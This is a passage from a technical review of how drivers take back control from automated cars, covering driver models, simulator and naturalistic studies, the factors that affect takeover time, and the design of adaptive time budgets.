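In a silent failure, the automation stops controlling the vehicle properly without alerting the driver. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response*, studied how people detect and correct such failures in automated lane keeping. McDonald and colleagues (2021) examined silent failures in convoys in a report for the American research centre Safe-D.

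Its simulator experiment put 64 people in an automated car that followed 1 s behind another at 65 mph. The car ahead either braked or changed lanes, revealing a stalled car. Each event had a critical and a less critical version, and half the participants received no alert. Takeover times differed significantly between the critical and less critical versions. The alert made no significant difference to takeover time or minimum time to collision, although median takeover times were longer without it in all four situations.

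This is weak evidence that silent failures are harmless. The researchers told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and they call the result a "best case scenario". They also excluded the 11 drives that ended in a crash, which removed some of the worst responses.

The team then fitted an accumulation model to the times at which drivers started braking:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = k\,\varepsilon(t) - M + \nu(t)$$

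Here $\varepsilon(t)$ is the difference between the looming the driver sees and what the driver expects, and $\nu(t)$ is noise. The driver brakes when $E$ reaches 1. The best fit had $k$ = 7.7 and $M$ = −0.3. Because $M$ is negative, evidence grows by 0.3 per second even when the looming matches what the driver expects, and at that rate would reach the threshold after about 3.3 s on average. $M$ may represent the effect of other cues, such as brake lights.

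The model matched the distribution of response times better than a standard reaction-time curve, scoring 0.06 against the curve's 0.15 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. However, the researchers had fitted the model's parameters to the observed times, and they report no separate test of braking onset on new drivers.

How hard drivers then braked was easier to predict in emergencies. A simple pattern, in which braking increases steadily and then stays constant, explained on average 90% of the variation in critical events but only 50% in the others, where drivers often braked several times. A model of swerving as a single preprogrammed steering movement, scaled to the looming, fitted new drives better than a model of continuous correction (r² of 0.77 against 0.69). Both models poorly predicted how drivers steadied the car afterwards (r² of about 0.3).

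The report also describes a model that predicts whether drivers only brake or also steer, based on 286 crashes and near-crashes from manual driving. Its reported accuracy of 96% is probably too high, because copies of the same event probably appeared in both the training and test data. Drivers steered in only 37 of the original events, so the researchers duplicated these to balance the data. The published scores match a test set of 145 events split almost evenly between the two responses, which suggests that the test set included duplicates.

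### Giving the driver beliefs about the automation

Active inference gives the simulated driver explicit beliefs, so it can represent a driver who is unsure whether to take over. Safe-D's *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models* lists Wei and colleagues (2022) as an early application of active inference to automation failures.

*Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* fitted an active inference model to simulator data and reproduced takeover times accurately. It then compared the fitted parameters with drivers' questionnaire answers. For drivers who reported more mental fatigue, the parameters implied more uncertainty about whether they needed to take over. Drivers who reported higher situation awareness had more precise beliefs about the road and how it would change. For drivers who trusted the automation more, a given belief about the state of the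 road was compatible with a wider range of conditions.

This goes further than fitting response times, because the questionnaires provide a separate check on what the parameters mean. The check is still indirect, since self-ratings of situation awareness may reflect confidence, and drivers with "more precise beliefs" could therefore be confident but wrong.

A model of manual driving shows how a stricter test could work. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who accumulates surprise about how the current plan is turning out and makes a new plan when the total reaches a threshold. The simulated driver can brake, swerve or do both, and takes 0.2 s to move a foot between pedals. The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand to match two kinds of conflict, then used the same values for a third,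 in which another car fails to give way at a junction. An equivalent test for takeovers would be to fit a model to one kind of takeover request and use it to predict responses to another.

Earlier active inference models of driving did not include emotion. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) adds it, and the simulated emotions agreed with earlier findings from similar situations.

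### Estimating the driver while the takeover happens

If a driver's condition can be inferred from the first movements of the wheel and pedals, it does not have to be known in advance. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver with three limitations: noisy perception of distance, aversion to looming and delayed action. After a takeover, their program tries many combinations of these limitations, keeps those that best explain the driver's recent movements, and uses them to predict what the driver will do next.

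The model was tested on 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulator built around a real car. Participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book until they had to avoid roadworks. The version of the model that updated detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not. The limitations it inferred also changed along with eye-tracking measures.

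The perception errors in Sun and colleagues' model are much smaller than those in Calvert and van Arem's. At a distance of 60 m, the largest noise used to train Sun and colleagues' model has a standard deviation of 2.2 m. The driver in Calvert and van Arem's worked example would misjudge the same distance by 24 m, always in the same direction. Asking drivers to estimate distances just after a takeover would help to show which errors are more realistic.

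Purely statistical systems can also predict takeovers. *DeepTake* (2020) used data from the vehicle, wearable sensors and a questionnaire to classify whether drivers intended to take over, how quickly they did so and how well, with accuracies of 96%, 93% and 83%. Such a system could help determine when to warn the driver. It is less useful in a traffic simulation, because a class such as "good" does not specify how hard the driver brakes.

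### Takeovers on real roads

Most of these models come from simulators, where a request or a staged event marks the start of the takeover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle.

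In 65.6% of the takeovers in which drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged. A simulation that starts the driver's response at the transfer of control would therefore start it too late in most of these takeovers. Many of these drivers also chose when to take over, unlike Calvert and van Arem's drivers, who receive control without notice.

Taking over did not end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. This percentage partly reflects how Wang and Zhou selected the cases, since time to collision usually keeps falling while a car is closing in. The timing is more informative. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about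 1.2 s after disengagement.

Wang and Zhou then fitted a car-following rule in which braking depends on looming, speed and gap. For drivers not used in the fitting, its median error in spacing over five seconds was 1.34 m when the rule was given the actual movements of the vehicle ahead and 1.84 m when it predicted them. They also applied the rule to the period before the takeover and found that disengagement was more likely when the vehicle ahead loomed more under automation than the rule predicted for a human driver.

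### What each model must be told about the driver

The models need different information and have passed different kinds of tests.

| Model | What the modeller must supply or estimate | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Calvert and van Arem | demand and duration of the takeover task; direction of perception errors | general agreement with earlier findings |
| McDonald and colleagues (2021), braking onset | sensitivity to looming, constant evidence and noise | response times from the experiment used for fitting |
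| *Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* | the driver's beliefs and how certain they are | simulator takeover times; links with questionnaires |
| Sun and colleagues | perception noise, looming aversion and delay, estimated during the takeover | simulator drives; comparison with eye tracking |
| Wang and Zhou | parameters of the braking rule | real takeovers by drivers not used for fitting |
| *DeepTake* | sensor data and questionnaire answers | classification accuracy |

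Wang and Zhou's test is the most demanding of these for braking, because it uses real roads and new drivers. But their rule does not predict when a driver will respond to a takeover request, and the drivers in the test were responsible for watching the road throughout. McDonald and colleagues' braking model predicts a response time, but for people with their hands on the wheel.

A modeller could combine the two, using accumulated evidence to start the response and the looming rule to control the braking. The combined model would still lack data on conditional automation, where a driver who is allowed to read is asked to take over several seconds before the system reaches its limit. Sun and colleagues recorded people who were reading, but their model starts only after the driver has pressed the brake and taken control.

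## What takeover experiments show about each class of factor

In experiments run mostly in driving simulators, researchers have timed many drivers who were reading, talking or watching a video when an automated car asked them to take over. These experiments should show which drivers need more time, but the results also depend on how each team measured a takeover and how long it gave people to respond.

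### Where the clock stops

The standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues explain that researchers interpret the start of manual driving in two ways. Some end the interval when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others end it at the first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues use deliberate input, partly because studies have found that the time to physical readiness changes little between situations.

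The choice of end point can change the measured takeover time by several seconds. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists the end points used in 13 earlier studies. In one, by Forster and colleagues, drivers who had been reading a magazine looked back at the road after about 1.4 s but took 5.7 to 7.8 s to put their hands on the wheel.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, covering 129 studies. Take-over time in these studies ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, and the overall mean is 2.72 s. The longest average, almost 20 s, comes from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 s, so it is weak evidence of how fast those drivers could have responded.

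Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so the distribution of takeover times is right-skewed. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher. Response times often follow a lognormal distribution. If takeover times do too, with this skew and a mean of 2.72 s, then the median is 2.42 s, but one driver in 20 takes more than 5.3 s and about one in 70 takes more than 7 s. Collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, so the average driver's time is a poor guide to safety.

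### Test drivers and ordinary drivers

Reported takeover times from real roads are much shorter. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) analysed tests of autonomous vehicles in California from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, the data include 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, and the mean for each manufacturer ranges from 0.83 to 3.10 s. The overall mean is 1.14 s, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis.

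Liang and colleagues treat this as a difference between real cars and simulators, but the drivers differed too. State rules required the test drivers in the Californian cars to watch the road at all times, while many participants in simulator experiments were reading or using a phone.

The road measurements also have their own definition of takeover time, which *Autonomous Vehicles*, another analysis of the Californian reports, gives as the time from the alert about a technology failure until the test driver assumes manual control. The mean was 0.83 s for Google and 0.84 s for Mercedes-Benz. The timed cases may not be typical of all handovers either. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counts 5,326 reported disengagements from 11 companies between September 2014 and January 2017, far more than the 1,143 takeovers with usable times.

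A fairer comparison would use the same measure on the road and in a simulator. Favaro and colleagues list one study that did this, by Eriksson and colleagues. Drivers with no other task completed their response in 3.08 s on the road and 4.56 s in the simulator. Simulators may therefore exaggerate takeover times, but this difference is proportionally smaller than the one between the Californian tests and the meta-analysis.

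### Age and gender

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, and two experiments in Liang and colleagues' review show how results differ. Körber and colleagues (2016) compared younger and older drivers at three traffic densities, with and without a phone conversation. The table gives the drivers' mean takeover times in seconds.

| Drivers and task | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
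|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no task | 2.58 | 3.32 | 3.52 |
| Younger, phone conversation | 2.76 | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Older, no task | 2.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Older, phone conversation | 2.62 | 3.25 | 3.56 |

The older drivers were 0.15 s faster on average across the six conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues (2018) instead found that older drivers were slower, taking 4.33 s on average compared with 3.61 s for younger drivers.

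The studies' designs could explain this. Körber and colleagues gave drivers 7 s before a likely collision, which pushes everyone to respond quickly. Li and colleagues used a less urgent situation, which let drivers take more time. Their drivers were also reading, which takes the eyes off the road, whereas a phone conversation need not. The older drivers may have needed longer to switch from reading to driving, or they may have chosen to be more careful. An experiment with the same reading task at high and low urgency would help separate these explanations.

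Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained a machine-learning model on 519 of the averages that Zhang and colleagues had collected. Age was the third most important of its 18 variables. Predicted takeover time rose with age until 45 and then fell.

This is weak evidence that people speed up after 45. The model uses the average age of each group of participants, and a group with an average of 45 could contain mostly people in their twenties and sixties. Few participants were over 45. Average age may also have identified individual studies, because a value such as 40.9 years could belong to only one of them. If results from the same study appeared in both the training and test data, age would look more useful than it is.

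Age may affect driving after a takeover differently from how it affects takeover time. Favaro and colleagues tested 40 drivers in a simulator and found that those over 55 drifted least within their lane after taking over. They concluded that their results did not support an age limit. The sample is small, but a rule based only on takeover time would not account for how steadily people drive afterwards.

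Evidence on gender is also mixed. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found no effect and another in which women took over faster.

### Experience and other traits

Experience of takeovers has a clearer effect on takeover time than age does. Zhang and colleagues found shorter times among people who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and Wu and colleagues report that people with more experience of automated driving respond faster. Brief training can also help. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Rydström and colleagues in which even novices kept their takeover times within safe limits after training.

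With repeated takeovers, drivers may become better at regaining control in general, or they may just learn to expect another blocked lane during the experiment. Gold, Happee and Bengler combined six simulator experiments in 2018 and found that repetition predicted takeover time, but two crashed vehicles blocked the lane in all six. To show that drivers had acquired a lasting skill, researchers would have to test them days later in a different situation.

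Years of manual driving appear to matter less. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fixed characteristics such as driving experience explained little of the variation in reaction time. This may be because taking over from an automated vehicle is partly a separate skill, which someone who has driven manually for 30 years may never have practised.

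On personality, Wu and colleagues cite one study in which extroverted drivers took over somewhat faster. One study is not enough to justify giving simulated extroverts a shorter takeover time.

### Non-driving tasks and fatigue

The effect of a non-driving task on takeover time depends mainly on whether the task occupies the hands or eyes. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within studies, correlated conditions with takeover times across studies, and combined the two approaches in a statistical model. In all three analyses, they found longer times with handheld devices and visual tasks. Ayoub and colleagues explain that drivers can respond faster when a device is mounted because they do not have to put it down. Tasks that involve only listening produce takeover times similar to those with no task.

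Some results do not fit this pattern neatly. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested seven combinations of visual, audible and vibrating takeover requests, and drivers on the phone took about 0.2 s longer on average to respond than those watching a video. Holding the phone could explain this, or the conversation may have been harder to interrupt. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers have not reached a consensus on the effects of non-driving tasks. How demanding a task is can also depend on how well the person knows it.

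Wu and colleagues cite evidence that a moderately engaging task can also counteract fatigue and return takeover time to normal after a driver has passively watched the road for a long time. Banning all other activities could therefore make some drivers slower to take over. The benefit of a task would depend on how tired the driver was and how easily they could put it aside.

Fatigue appears to affect driving after the takeover more reliably than it affects takeover time. A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues lists four factors that significantly influence takeover time: time budget, repeated exposure, failures without a warning, and handheld tasks. It adds several more for control after the takeover, including fatigue, alcohol, trust and non-handheld tasks.

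This helps to reconcile the review with Saxby and colleagues' experiment, in which passive fatigue slowed drivers' responses to a hazard that appeared minutes after they had taken back control. The delay was therefore not a takeover time. A simulation that represented fatigue only as a longer takeover time could miss a poor response to the next hazard.

Evidence on other driver states is inconsistent. Ayoub and colleagues cite a study in which alcohol lengthened takeover time, although McDonald and colleagues do not include alcohol in their list of four factors. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which angry drivers took longer, but Ayoub and colleagues cite research in which emotion made no difference.

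### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how several constructs relate in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*. They asked 42 people to complete 21 simulated takeovers each, with a time budget of 10 s. Before the takeover requests, participants did memory exercises, counted backwards, worked out directions or had no task. The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements, and measured workload and trust with questionnaires.

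In the study's statistical model, a driver whose workload was one standard deviation higher took 0.20 standard deviations longer to take over, and a driver whose trust was one standard deviation higher took 0.14 standard deviations longer. If takeover times had a standard deviation of 1 s, these delays would be 0.20 s and 0.14 s. Drivers with more trust also controlled the car slightly more smoothly after taking over, braking less and deviating less from their lane.

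Bodily signals and eye movements were related to takeovers only indirectly, through workload or trust. A faster system for measuring skin conductance would therefore help only to the extent that skin conductance indicates trust. But the study cannot establish that workload and trust influenced the takeovers rather than the reverse, because participants completed the questionnaires after each takeover. The researchers told them to describe how they had felt beforehand, but a bad takeover could still have lowered their trust ratings. The model also had a score of 0.931 on one measure of fit, below the 0.95 that the researchers list as acceptable.

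Takeover time did not predict takeover quality. A driver who takes three seconds to respond may have used the time to check the next lane, and may steer better than one who grabs the wheel within a second. Trust was associated with slower but smoother responses, so judging drivers only by takeover time would make trust look harmful.

Evidence on situation awareness relies heavily on where drivers look. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) computed a single score from pupil size and the durations of eye movements and fixations in the 5 s before a takeover request. The score contributed more than any other variable to a model that predicted each driver's reaction-time class. The model was correct in 81.8% of test cases.

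That accuracy is uncertain. Wan and colleagues kept 108 trials from 27 people and reserved a fifth of the trials for the test, so the figure probably means 18 correct predictions out of 22. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. They split the trials at random, so the same person could appear in both training and testing. They also did not check the score against questions about the traffic, so it might reflect tiredness or interest in a video instead of awareness.

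The experiment illustrates how a state and a construct can lead to different conclusions. Reading news and sending messages produced different eye movements from watching entertainment videos, but reaction times did not differ significantly. The reaction time ended with a button press, which drivers can make before they understand what is happening on the road.

Drivers can badly misjudge their own takeovers. In Favaro and colleagues' experiment, cars left their lane unintentionally in 69% of cases, yet all but one of the 40 participants described the takeover as successful. Ratings they make before a takeover may be more useful. Azimi and colleagues describe earlier work by Liang and colleagues in which people who felt they had less spare capacity took longer to take over, which fits Fuller's account.

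### When the situation matters more than the driver

In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, which covered more than one class of factor, traffic density changed the average takeover time more than a phone conversation or the driver's age did. Moving from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 s, with most of the increase between light and medium density. A phone conversation added 0.15 s, and older drivers took over 0.15 s sooner than younger ones.

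The two most important variables in Ayoub and colleagues' model, urgency and time budget, both describe the situation. High urgency reduced the predicted takeover time by up to almost 1 s, and low urgency increased it by up to almost 1.5 s. Gold, Happee and Bengler likewise found that time budget and traffic density had significant effects, while age and the load from a non-driving task had only minor ones.

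Azimi and colleagues tested two hazards, each at three levels of distraction. The hazard had the largest effect on the takeover. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable with pedestrians than at a crash scene, while conversation and a memory task had smaller effects on control of the car. Part of the difference between the hazards is unavoidable, because even an alert driver may have to wait for a pedestrian to move.

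The size of such effects depends on what researchers choose to vary. Wan and colleagues found no significant difference between taking over on a clear road and taking over before an exit, but both situations had a time budget of 5 s and required only a button press. Experiments also rarely include drivers who are asleep or very drunk. Among the drivers researchers usually test, the situation matters more than the driver, but the reverse would probably be true if the driver were asleep.

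### Why the factors are hard to separate

Confounding occurs when two possible causes change together, so researchers cannot tell which produced the result. It affects both collections of past studies and many individual experiments.

Time budget is an especially awkward factor because designers choose it based on takeover time, which it also affects. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which each extra second of budget added 0.2 to 0.3 s to takeover time. Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis also found that time budget influences both takeover time and the outcome of the takeover. The table gives results from six experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, from teams led by Gold, Clark, Dogan, Huang, Shahini and Wu.

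| Team | Time budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, 2013 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Clark, 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| Dogan, 2021 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang, 2022 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini, 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu, 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

Takeover time was longer with the longest budget than with the shortest in five of the six experiments, but the increase ranged from 0.01 to 0.40 s per extra second of budget. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which compared different studies, the mean rose from 1.14 s with a 3 s budget to 3.04 s with a 7 s budget, or almost 0.5 s per extra second. Studies with longer budgets may also have used more complicated situations or more distracting tasks, which would exaggerate the effect of the budget.

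Drivers who respond later when they have more time may not need the extra time. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Rewarding fast but safe responses could help do this.

Two variables sometimes overlap by definition. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, a situation counts as highly urgent when a collision is at most 8 s away, so urgency and time budget partly measure the same thing. A model can divide their shared effect between them in several ways without changing its predictions much.

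Other overlaps between factors are accidental. Ayoub and colleagues found that visual takeover requests were associated with shorter takeover times in urgent situations, although visual requests are usually slower to attract attention. They also found that 44% of the urgent cases with a visual request came from high-fidelity simulators, compared with 19% of those without one. High-fidelity simulators were associated with shorter times, which may explain the result.

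A factor's effect is also harder to estimate when it causes another factor. Suppose a phone game delays takeovers by 0.5 s, of which 0.3 s comes from the higher workload it creates. A statistical model that includes both the game and workload would attribute only 0.2 s to the game. This is the correct figure for the delay that does not come through workload, but a designer deciding whether to allow the game needs to know the full 0.5 s delay. Putting factors into separate classes does not solve this problem, because a driver state such as distraction can influence a construct such as workload.

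### What a vehicle can know in time

A car that adapts to its driver has to predict takeover time before it issues the request. For each kind of information, the table gives Liang and colleagues' rating of the evidence and shows whether the information is available early enough for that prediction.

| Information | Rating by Liang and colleagues | Available before the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Road and traffic conditions | widely validated | yes, as far as sensors and maps reach |
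| Features of the automation, such as the time budget | widely validated | yes |
| Physical readiness | widely validated | only partly |
| User profile | moderately validated | yes |
| Visual attention | emerging | yes, from cameras |
| Cognitive state | emerging | yes, if the signals are reliable |

Steering and pedal sensors are most informative about a driver's physical readiness once the driver starts to move. Before the takeover request, they may show only that the driver's hands and feet are off the controls, which is normal in conditional automation. The sensor data are therefore more useful for deciding whether to give a second warning than when to give the first.

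The classes therefore differ in how useful they are to a vehicle. The vehicle can store a driver's age and past takeovers, but age has no consistent effect on takeover. Holding a phone has a fairly consistent effect, and a camera could detect it without any inference about the driver's thoughts. Workload may also be useful, but its effects in Wang and colleagues' experiment were small compared with the differences between drivers and situations.

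Current prediction errors are also large enough to matter. Ayoub and colleagues' model was off by 0.5 s on average when predicting group averages, and individual drivers vary much more. The researchers warn that the model may not be suitable for identifying an exact safe time, and they recommend adapting it with data on each driver. Wu and colleagues add that models trained mostly on simulator data have limited value for predicting takeovers on real roads.

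### Adding a buffer to the prediction

Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget, which the vehicle calculates as

$$B = T + b$$

where $T$ is the predicted takeover time and $b$ is a buffer. The buffer leaves time to carry out the manoeuvre, allows for errors in the prediction and reduces the pressure on the driver. If the system predicts that a driver will need 3 s and adds 6 s, it issues the request 9 s before the limit. At 120 km/h, that is 300 m away, so the vehicle must be able to detect or anticipate the limit at that distance.

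Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 s and an average buffer of 6.00 s across ten studies that recommended a time budget and reported takeover times. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

These averages depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A team that compares 4 s with 7 s and recommends 7 s, for example, has not shown that 10 s would be worse. Wu's team recommended 15 s, which implies a buffer of almost 12 s. Without that study, the average buffer falls to about 5.3 s.

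Liang and colleagues also suggest that drivers who take longer prefer a longer buffer. The ten studies offer little support for this, since the correlation between takeover time and buffer is only about 0.2 and disappears when the same study is left out. A better argument for a longer buffer is Zhang and colleagues' finding that takeover times vary more in conditions where the average is longer. With the lognormal distribution above, one driver in 20 exceeds a mean of 2.72 s by at least 2.6 s. If the mean rises to 4 s and the distribution keeps its shape, one in 20 exceeds it by at least 3.9 s. The buffer would therefore have to grow to protect the same share of drivers.

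The formula is circular, since a longer budget tends to lengthen takeover time. Suppose that takeover time is 0.49 s plus a quarter of the budget, and that the buffer is 6 s. Solving the two equations gives a budget of 8.65 s and a takeover time of 2.65 s. Suppose also that holding a phone adds 1 s to takeover time. If the system adds 1 s to the budget, the driver takes 3.90 s to take over, which leaves a buffer of 5.75 s. Keeping the full 6 s requires a budget of about 10 s.

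A driver who is slower to take over only because there is no hurry does not need a longer time budget. A system that treats every delay as a need for more time could keep making its requests earlier without making takeovers safer. The buffer should depend on how often drivers fail to complete the manoeuvre. Li and colleagues took this approach in 2021, comparing buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s. They found that 4 s was the shortest that met their limit on collisions.

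Rules have so far relied on a fixed minimum time. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request (a "transition demand"), the car must wait at least 10 s from the start of the request before beginning its emergency stop, except after a severe failure. This is longer than most of the time budgets in the experiments above, but it does not adapt to a driver who needs longer or ensure that the driver understands the traffic when they take control.

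### The proposed inverted U

Liang and colleagues expect takeover outcomes to follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers react too strongly or crash. More time improves the outcome up to a peak. Beyond that, extra time hardly improves safety, and the request comes so early that it is inefficient or annoying and drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

The left side of the curve, which covers short time budgets, has reasonable support because drivers cannot avoid a hazard if they run out of time. The right side, which covers long ones, is less certain. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 s and considered 10 s acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, but older people in Yin and Pan's study preferred 45 s to 15 s. The best budget may also vary with speed. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 s too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

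The curve remains qualitative partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators, including collisions, steering, workload and comfort, and these can conflict. For example, braking abruptly can increase the minimum time to collision but makes the takeover less comfortable.

The location of the peak depends on how designers weight these measures. Suppose that extending the time budget from 10 to 20 s raises a safety score from 90 to 92 but lowers a comfort score from 80 to 74. If both count equally, the overall score falls from 85 to 83, but if safety makes up 80% of the total, it rises from 88 to 88.4.

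Liang and colleagues propose simulator experiments with time budgets ranging from very short to excessively long, scaled to the takeover times seen in similar conditions. Researchers would combine objective measures with drivers' ratings and fit a curve for each level of takeover time. To make the results useful for safety, they would also have to report how the slowest drivers performed, because the budget with the best average performance could still give some of them too little time.
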